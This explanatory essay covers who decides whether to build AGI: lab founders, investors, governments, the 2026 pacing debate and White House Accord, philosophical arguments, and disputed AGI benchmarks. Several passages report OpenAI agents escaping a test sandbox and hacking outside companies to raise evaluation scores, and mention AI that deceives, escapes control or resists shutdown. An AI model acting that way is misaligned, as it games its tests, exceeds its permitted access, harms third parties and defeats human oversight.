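# Collective Decisions About Whether to Pursue Artificial General Intelligence

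## Who decides today whether general AI is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several large technology companies have made it their goal. They fund the work with private capital and choose its direction internally. If they succeed, the effects will reach people everywhere, most of whom have never had a chance to say whether they want it. Governments write some of the rules. Philosophers, campaigners and, lately, some of the companies' own employees have considered whether anyone outside the companies should decide whether to pursue AGI, and how they could.

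A few terms recur in that debate. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A decision is legitimate if even people who disagree with it have reason to accept it, as those who voted for the loser have reason to accept the result of a fair election. Deliberation is discussion in which people hear evidence, weigh one another's reasons and may change their minds before they decide.

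AGI has rival definitions, and a useful one to start with comes from the physicist Aguirre (2025). In *Keep the Future Human*, he defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy (acting without constant oversight), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), all at or above top human level. He wants governments to bar that combination and encourage what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable so long as it does not combine all three. He thinks a society could refuse AGI and keep most of what it likes about AI. Many of AGI's proponents would deny that tools can deliver as much, but people overlook this option when they ask only whether "AI" should go ahead.

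President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) reported that the order also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. In US official documents, "Super Intelligence" may now refer to any AI, while Aguirre and most people who argue about the subject use the term in its older and much narrower sense.

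### Three decisions

People who argue about "building AGI" may mean any of three decisions: whether to pursue it at all, what to pursue it for, and how fast and under what conditions to proceed. People can agree on one of these and disagree on another. Someone can want AI that finds new drugs but see no need for AGI to get it, and someone else can accept the goal of AGI but insist that the labs take thirty years to reach it. A ban on superintelligence would settle the first decision, whereas a law requiring a lab to admit outside inspectors sets conditions on work that is presumed to go ahead.

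In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that people used to ask whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as though the risk were fixed. He came to think that the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, so he turned from the question of whether to build AI to the question of how to build it.

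That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether to build general AI. If the risk depends on how much care developers take, then a judgement about going ahead depends on how much care they will take under competition, and Amodei's critics doubt it will be enough. Amodei gives separate reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe construction is possible. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic part of this more than he argues for it.

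### Who makes them now

In practice, the founders of AI companies have decided whether to pursue AGI. Aguirre notes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were all founded specifically to pursue AGI, and that Meta and Microsoft later took a similar path. He quotes OpenAI's charter, which states the goal as "artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity". The founders named humanity as the beneficiary but provided no procedure by which it could accept or decline. DeepMind, now part of Google, gave its mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". This mission leaves the uses to be decided after the technology is built, so its purpose stays almost entirely open.

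The people who make this decision also have the power to reverse it. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By "we" he means Anthropic. Even if he is sincere, nobody outside the company has a part in forming that belief.

Investors also have a say, mostly over purpose and pace. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who don't buy the shares bear the same risk as those who do, without the possible return. The company listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News,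 2026).

It is unclear whether shareholders will push for speed. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that when Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model, on 30 November, the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and a delay of six weeks. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said that his company would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expects such decisions to be harder with public shareholders.

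Boards of directors have formal authority over chief executives, though there is little public evidence that any board has considered whether to build AGI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, but the public has no vote in their decisions.

Governments mostly work on the third decision. They make rules about testing, reporting, sale and use, and sometimes postpone them, as the European Union has done by delaying its main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027. Export controls are probably the closest governments come to deciding who may build frontier AI. The United States uses them to limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, but they don't restrain American labs. Politicians can also apply pressure informally. After Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia in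 November 2026, the board said that it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the board reversed itself within a week, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. An administration willing to do that over one executive could presumably also press a frontier lab about its goals, though so far Trump has tended to favour faster development.

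### How the pace became a public matter

The argument reached a wide public in the summer of 2026 as one about how fast to develop AI. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman calls it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities.

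A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, which was perhaps easier because it committed nobody to slowing down.

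Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in the OpenAI incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

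He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
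3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei calls the second step "Democratic Coordination". "Democratic" refers to the countries where the companies are based, not to any vote by citizens. He also said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, so the whole plan falls under the third decision.

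Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Governments were much less enthusiastic. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". His adviser David Sacks told the labs they were free to slow down by themselves if they thought it necessary. Beijing warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen offered to help with evaluation and early warning but insisted that Europe must "stay in the race". The campaign group Eumans, which collected these replies in an opinion piece for Eunews, concluded that the pace still depends on founders' judgement and investors' patience.

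Sacks's answer returns the decision to the companies, but there is a fairly strong argument that they cannot carry it out alone. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), describes a race among American labs that fear one another and a race between the American and Chinese governments, which also fear one another. The race between the governments serves as the excuse for the race among the labs.

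Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, the hunters can bring down the stag only if all of them hold their posts, and a hunter leaves to chase a hare only when he stops trusting the rest. If they are right, no world power has to force the players to slow down, as long as each can see that the others are keeping to the agreement. Part of their remedy is a global citizens' assembly that would serve as a trusted witness. But the analogy holds only if every player prefers a shared slowdown to a solitary lead. A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins overall may prefer the lead, and the prisoner's dilemma would then describe his situation better.

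In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communications scholar Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objected that Amodei's own company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. He saw no good reason to let the industry police itself, even if the concern is genuine.

### The White House Accord

The US government chose to let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reports differ on whether Sam Altman or Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed for OpenAI. Leading figures from Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026).

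Under the accord, each company is to have four layers of control: technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The companies have no common auditor or agreed method of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories acknowledged that it might one day make sense to write the steps into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

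The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". All four layers concern the conditions of development, and none assigns an auditor or a committee to consider whether a company should be seeking AGI.

### From October to December 2026

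The American midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, brought the question of whether to build general AI closer to voters than it had been before. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and that voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But these measures are about buildings that use a great deal of electricity and water. A person could support all of them while having no view about AGI, or even while favouring it.

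The bills before Congress go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a lab's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, directly addresses whether to build advanced AI. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. It defines superintelligence partly by capacities such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems without authorisation and carrying on when a human tries to shut the system down. Some of these look closer to what the agents did in July than to a mind that surpasses every human, so the bill might cover systems that its title doesn't suggest.

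Congress had passed neither bill by early December. The new members take their seats in January, but Trump remains president and the Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press article published by WPXI, reports that the lawmakers have many proposals but no clear consensus on which could become law.

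The companies continued both to speed up development and to support restraint. On 5 November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, with five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference is understandable for a company with rivals, and is a fair indication of how much restraint one lab will accept alone.

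Altman and Brockman responded within hours with a statement that, according to UA.News, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence might become. How far machines should surpass people is now part of the decision about whether to build general AI and for what purpose, rather than a technical detail of pace, and two executives made the proposal.

Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which concerns decisions made after it is built. Aguirre thinks humanity as a whole should deliberate and decide beforehand whether to take such a momentous and irreversible step, rather than let it happen by default in a race. A small number of people have chosen a goal whose pursuit affects everyone. Neither safety audits nor limits on the pace of development can settle whether that goal needs everyone's backing or, if it does,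 how everyone could give it.

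## What it means to pursue general intelligence for its own sake

The founders of the frontier labs chose AGI as their goal, and whether other people should have a say in that choice depends partly on why the founders want it. If a company wants a machine that finds new drugs, other people can ask whether the drugs are worth the risk, but they have no further benefit to weigh when someone simply wants general intelligence to exist.

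### Ends and means

To want something for its own sake is to want it as an end. Philosophers call a thing's value as an end its final value, and its value as a means to something else its instrumental value. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (1996) separates this distinction from the one between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from some other source. Philosophers had usually treated the two distinctions as the same. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) explain in *A Distinction in Value*, the traditional assumption was that to value a thing for its own sake is to value it for its internal properties.

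Korsgaard's counterexamples include mink coats and enamelled frying pans. People who want a mink coat won't swap it for a plastic parka that keeps out the cold better, so they don't want it only as a means to warmth. But they might not want it at all if nobody could wear it. They value the coat for its own sake on condition that it is useful. Fletcher (2008) points out in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value* that the condition could also be rarity or historical significance. A researcher could therefore value the first AGI for its own sake because it was the first.

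Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, points out that a man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage without using it as a means to anything. Valuing a thing as an instrument therefore means, more exactly, valuing it for its effects, not just for the sake of something else. She also notes that the way people value a thing may not match the value it has. Penicillin had instrumental value long before anyone knew of it, and a miser values money for its own sake although its value is instrumental.

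On this account, someone pursues AGI for its own sake if they want AGI to exist as an end, whatever else they also hope to get from it. The parka example suggests a test. Suppose that Tool AI, the kind that Aguirre would permit, could deliver every benefit people expect from AGI, at the same cost and with less risk. Someone who wants AGI only as a means should accept Tool AI instead, so anyone who refuses either doubts that it is as good or wants AGI for its own sake. The test doesn't always show which, because most of AGI's proponents do have this doubt.

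### The reasons builders give

The founders of the field seem to have wanted to understand minds. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". If so, a working machine would show that the description was right, so building one would be a means to knowledge. They listed seven topics, from language to creativity, none of which was a practical application. But they never stated why they wanted the knowledge, or whether they would have been content with the description alone.

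This motive fits today's labs less well. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), argues that AI research is no longer concerned with modelling human cognition. It also criticizes researchers for confusing science with engineering, and for often reporting benchmark scores without stating a hypothesis that the result could refute. A lab can build a very capable system this way and learn little about how minds work.

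The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts a conversation at the Royal Society in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, predicted that political systems would use AI "to terrorize people". The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

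Hinton was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said, "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. Hinton expected bad effects and wanted to continue anyway, so he was plainly treating something as an end. But he valued the discovery, and might have been satisfied with a machine that worked once and never left the laboratory.

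Hinton later changed his mind. McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton* relays a New York Times interview in which Hinton recalled that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark. The newspaper noted that he no longer did. He consoled himself instead with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This excuse implies at most that holding back would have achieved nothing, which is not a reason to want AGI.

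Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief founder, spoke at the same Royal Society meeting. The New Yorker reports that the "everything else" in the company's mission included climate change, disease and poverty, which he hoped artificial scientists would help to solve. Hassabis therefore saw AGI as a means to many other ends.

Profit is also an instrumental reason to pursue AGI. OpenAI's charter, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote it, defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Investors can infer from this definition where the money would come from, although a definition isn't a motive. Aguirre thinks the companies hope to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion of annual output by replacing paid labour. An investor who wants only the return should accept Tool AI if it is equally profitable.

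Almost no AI builders say publicly that AGI should exist regardless of what it does for people. Bostrom, who doesn't build AI, comes closer. He told his Royal Society audience that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity, but he then described it as a portal to humanity's long-term potential, which makes it a means to something else. In conversation, he also suggested that there could be "extremely valuable mental states" beyond those that human brains allow. He was talking about uploaded and expanded human minds, but someone could want artificial minds for the same reason.

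In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) allows that an AGI might have a dignity of its own, though he regards the prospect as highly speculative. If it did, a company that built AGI only for profit would be making the mistake of treating something valuable in itself as a mere tool.

### A means to everything

Even if most builders want AGI as a means to everything else, the charge that they pursue it for its own sake may be understandable, because that end is so open-ended. Someone saving for a house knows when to stop, and would happily accept the house as a gift. If they were saving for whatever they might one day want, they would have no stopping point, and no particular gift would replace the savings. While they kept saving, other people would find it hard to tell them from a miser, who wants money for its own sake.

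The same applies to a lab. Narrow tools that cured several diseases would be a success for a company that wanted to cure them, but a company that wanted to solve everything else would still have nearly all of its work left. Pursuing general intelligence also lets people put off deciding what the technology is for, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt".

A goal can be reasonable even when it is a means to unspecified ends, as health and literacy are. The philosopher John Rawls based much of his theory of justice on what he called primary goods, such as income and basic liberties, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. But while a child who learns to read can use the skill for her own purposes, the benefits of AGI would depend heavily on the purposes of those who controlled it. The phrase "everything else" does not specify whose problems they would solve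 first. DeepMind's founders seem to have recognised part of this problem. When they sold the company to Google, they insisted that nobody use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer to its goal.

Wanting AGI as an end still differs from wanting it as a means to unspecified ends, and the difference matters when there is evidence of harm. Someone who wants AGI only for its effects has to give it up if those effects would be bad on balance, while someone who wants it as an end can accept them. Critics can therefore challenge Hassabis's reason more easily than Hinton's, by asking for evidence that AGI would solve the problems Hassabis named and that nothing safer would.

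Whether general intelligence could have final value depends on what intelligence is. Tasioulas criticises the view, which he attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that intelligence is competence at finding means to given ends. On that view, a machine that destroyed humanity in order to make paper clips could count as superintelligent. Intelligence of this kind is worth only as much as the ends it serves, so anyone who pursues it as an end is like a miser who treats money as an end. An enthusiast could reply that true intelligence includes judging which ends are worth having. That may be so, but the enthusiast would then have to build something other than a system that does well at whatever tasks people set it.

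### The argument from freedom of research

Researchers who want AGI for the sake of discovery can appeal to an older defence of science. Two classic statements of it are *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the American president by Vannevar Bush, who had directed the country's wartime research, and "The Republic of Science" (1962), an essay by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Neither was about AI. If we extend their reasoning to AGI, it goes roughly like this:

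1. New scientific knowledge is valuable in itself and eventually brings practical benefits.
2. Nobody can predict which inquiries will produce it.
3. Scientists who choose their own problems and judge one another's results will discover more than scientists who work under outside direction.
4. So society should leave scientists free to choose their problems.
5. Building AGI is scientific inquiry.
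6. So society should leave researchers free to build AGI.

Bush traced scientific progress to "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice", but his case to the president rested mainly on benefits to health, employment and national security. He wanted public money to be spent by an agency that answered to the president and Congress. Scientists would choose the problems, and elected officials would decide how much science to pay for.

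Polanyi explained why the freedom should work by imagining a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each works separately, they gain little from being a group, and if one person directs them, the group can move only as fast as the director thinks. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond to every piece the others fit. He thought scientists coordinate themselves in this way, and told would-be planners that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it".

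To illustrate how unpredictable science is, Polanyi recalled that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, and the atomic bomb followed within months. The story can support the other side equally well, because if experts can't foresee the benefits of research, they can't foresee its harms either. Governments also directed the bomb project towards a practical goal from the start, so at least the engineering side of science can take direction.

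Polanyi's argument also fits frontier labs badly. The scientists he describes pick their own problems and publish what they find, and independent colleagues judge it. The leaders of a frontier lab set a common goal for thousands of employees and keep many of the results secret. If central direction harms science, it presumably does so whether a minister or a chief executive is in charge. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with many specific goals and approaches, so in this respect they are closer to Polanyi than the labs are.

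### Kitcher's well-ordered science

The philosopher Philip Kitcher rejects the idea that scientists can identify the important questions without reference to what people care about. There are endlessly many truths, most of them trivial, and only human interests and purposes pick out the ones worth finding. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) he proposes that science is "well-ordered" when its agenda matches the one that an ideal group of citizens would choose. Their deliberation proceeds in steps:

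1. Representatives of the different viewpoints in a society arrive with whatever preferences they already have.
2. Experts tutor them in what the sciences have found, which questions remain open and what the answers might make possible. The representatives revise their preferences.
3. They explain their needs to one another and revise again, each giving weight to what the others want.
4. They draw up a common list of the outcomes they hope research will bring, and vote if they cannot agree.
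5. Experts estimate how likely various projects are to bring about those outcomes. A disinterested arbitrator works out which agendas would serve the list best at different levels of spending.
6. The representatives choose a budget and an agenda. They also set moral limits on how scientists may carry out the research, and decide how society should apply the results.

Kitcher uses this conversation as a standard for judging real institutions and doesn't require anyone to hold it. Many of the objections are to this use. Nobody can observe what ideal representatives would choose, so a lab and its critics can each claim that the representatives would agree with them. Kitcher accepts that he has described a goal without saying how to reach it, but that omission makes the standard hard to use when the parties already disagree.

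The tutoring is another weak point. Representatives who know little about AI would depend on experts, many of whom work for the labs or hope to. Those experts also disagree about whether AGI would bring abundance or catastrophe, and the arbitrator cannot turn their disagreement into one reliable estimate. Kitcher could answer that ordinary politics has the same problems and does less to address them. The representatives could also hear the experts disagree, which might make them more cautious.

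Polanyi would object that people can only list the outcomes they can imagine, so research driven by curiosity would lose out to practical projects. This objection seems less serious than it sounds, because once the representatives understood how science had surprised people in the past, they could set aside money for undirected research. Some of them would also value the knowledge for its own sake.

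The larger difficulty for AGI is that private investors pay for most of the work. Kitcher's representatives divide up a society's research budget, and a lab that raises its own money can reply that it isn't asking for a share of that budget. The representatives' limits on methods and applications would still apply to a private lab. But whether they could rightly impose those limits depends on what citizens owe one another as equals, and Kitcher's account of a good research agenda doesn't settle that question by itself.

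### Inquiring, building and releasing

Someone could accept everything Bush and Polanyi said about science and still deny that building AGI is scientific inquiry. John Stuart Mill defended free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859), but he also wrote there that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". Research involves both opinions and actions, and how far a freedom to inquire extends to building and releasing things seems to depend on what a researcher builds.

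A mathematician who proves a theorem makes nothing but the proof, which affects the world only if other people act on it. Publishing it can still do harm. For example, a fast method of factoring large numbers would let criminals break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts, so its discoverer should probably warn the banks before telling everyone else. Kitcher argues that scientists sometimes ought not to pursue a question at all, because people would predictably use the answer against those who are already disadvantaged. Even then, he opposes a legal ban, which he expects would do more harm than good. Some work on AGI is also theoretical. McCarthy and colleagues thought that self-improvement "can be studied abstractly as well", and freedom of inquiry surely covers such study.

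Astronomers cannot do their work without building, so freedom of inquiry would be of little use to them if it excluded telescopes. But it has never allowed them to build wherever they like. In 2019 Native Hawaiian protesters blocked the road up Mauna Kea to stop the construction of a giant telescope on a mountain they hold sacred. They objected to what the construction would do to the mountain, not to anyone learning about distant galaxies. A telescope collects light without changing the stars, so once astronomers have a site, they have dealt with most of the effects on other people.

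A self-improving AI system resembles a telescope in that researchers may have to build one to learn how it behaves. Unlike a telescope, the system acts, and each improvement changes it, so researchers may soon be running something that nobody had examined when the work began. It is also harder to contain within a laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during an evaluation, the part of the work most like taking a measurement. Those companies suffered the effects of the experiment regardless of whether OpenAI had put the agents on sale. Biologists faced a similar problem with recombinant DNA and cloning, where the experiment itself could be what people feared.

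The freedom to inquire therefore gives some support to building such a system, but only as much as the scientific question requires, and only if the researchers can contain it. It gives much less support to building the most capable system possible, and almost none to selling it.

Defenders of the labs could answer that some questions can be studied only in the largest systems, because a small model may never show how a very capable one deceives people or escapes control. That is probably true, but much of this knowledge is urgent only because somebody intends to build very capable systems, so gaining it cannot be the whole reason for building them. Their answer is also a claim about benefits, which people outside the labs can weigh against the risks.

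The labs can still appeal to companies' ordinary freedom to make and sell things without first asking the public. That freedom does not depend on the value of discovery, and governments have long limited it by requiring licences for products such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

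## Why there is no agreed test of success

A regulator can judge whether a medicine works because the manufacturer has said which illness it treats and a trial can show whether patients get better. AGI has no comparable test, and in September 2026 people looking at the same results from one system disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived.

A success criterion is a stated test of whether researchers have reached their goal. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the end of the decade. When NASA did this in July 1969, everyone could see that it had succeeded, including those who thought it a waste of money. The criterion had been useful long before then, because engineers could judge a design by whether it would get astronauts there and back, and Congress could ask how much closer its spending had brought NASA to the goal.

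People can pursue some shared goals without a test of success. Friends can plan a good holiday without saying what would count as one, since little depends on the answer. The test matters more when some people pursue a goal at other people's risk, because if only they can interpret it, they can announce success early or put it off indefinitely. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that whoever defines AGI also determines when a company can say it has arrived, which can move valuations and trigger or delay regulation. A law against AGI would need a test too, since courts would have to know what the law forbids.

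### Judging GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he believed Astra met the bar for AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Days earlier, Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang of Nvidia also declared that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that making such announcements without first defining the term confuses the debate, and that Astra fell short of the usual definitions, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

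OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow, up from 18.1% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, Astra scored 59.3%. OpenAI gives no human scores for either test, so these results show rapid progress but not that Astra outperforms the people who do such work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

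The charter's definition is also imprecise. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and if the work includes nursing and bricklaying, no system without a body could pass. Economic value also changes, because the price of a task falls when machines do it cheaply. Machines could therefore take over much of today's paid work while humans still did most of the work that commanded a high price. Some forecasters avoid this problem by asking whether AI could do more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025.

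Under the partnership that OpenAI and Microsoft began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A great deal of money therefore depended on the definition of AGI, and the contract needed a more definite one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its versions. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because this test is based on what investors were owed rather than on what a machine can do, a narrow system that designed one enormously profitable drug might pass it.

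In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) stated that OpenAI would share revenue with it until the panel did so. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. If so, the companies had replaced a disputed threshold with a date, and when Astra appeared four months later, neither had a contractual reason to ask whether it was AGI. The old profit test would have required OpenAI to show that its systems could earn $100 billion, and its launch announcement for Astra contains no such estimate.

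"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI would match the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one would match the top tenth. The tasks include metacognitive ones, such as knowing how far to trust one's own answers. "Levels of AGI" placed the language models of the time at "emerging", one level below competent.

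Astra is probably past the competent level in mathematics and programming, but it looks weaker at recognising its own ignorance. Its hallucination rate on one independent test of knowledge was 51%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This rate is roughly how often it invents an answer when it doesn't know one. The result was much better than the previous 92%, but still hardly competent. It is unclear how much such a weakness should count, because the DeepMind researchers described what a suite of tests would need but didn't build one.

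The consultancy Forrester declared Astra a "competent AGI" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but it used its own definition, which requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system that needed close supervision would fail OpenAI's requirement of high autonomy.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise of the definitions. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. Following a standard theory of human cognition, it covers ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total, and a system must score 100% to qualify as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics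 but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't appear to have published a score for Astra. If it also scored zero for memory storage, it could reach at most 90% overall and would not count as AGI. OpenAI says that Astra can keep searchable notes during long programming tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities, not workarounds for missing ones. Whether such notes are a kind of memory or a substitute for it is a matter of judgement, and the same question caused a dispute over Astra's best-known result.

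### One test with two scores

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. A system that performs well only on what its developers prepared it for would therefore show little intelligence. He says we will have AGI when it "becomes outright impossible" to create benchmarks that are easy for humans but that AI cannot solve.

The latest in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then win. Their score depends on how many actions they need compared with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it can remember. The standard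 harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

OpenAI had criticised the standard harness before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. In long games, it also lost access to its earliest moves. When the engineers changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve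 the games under those conditions.

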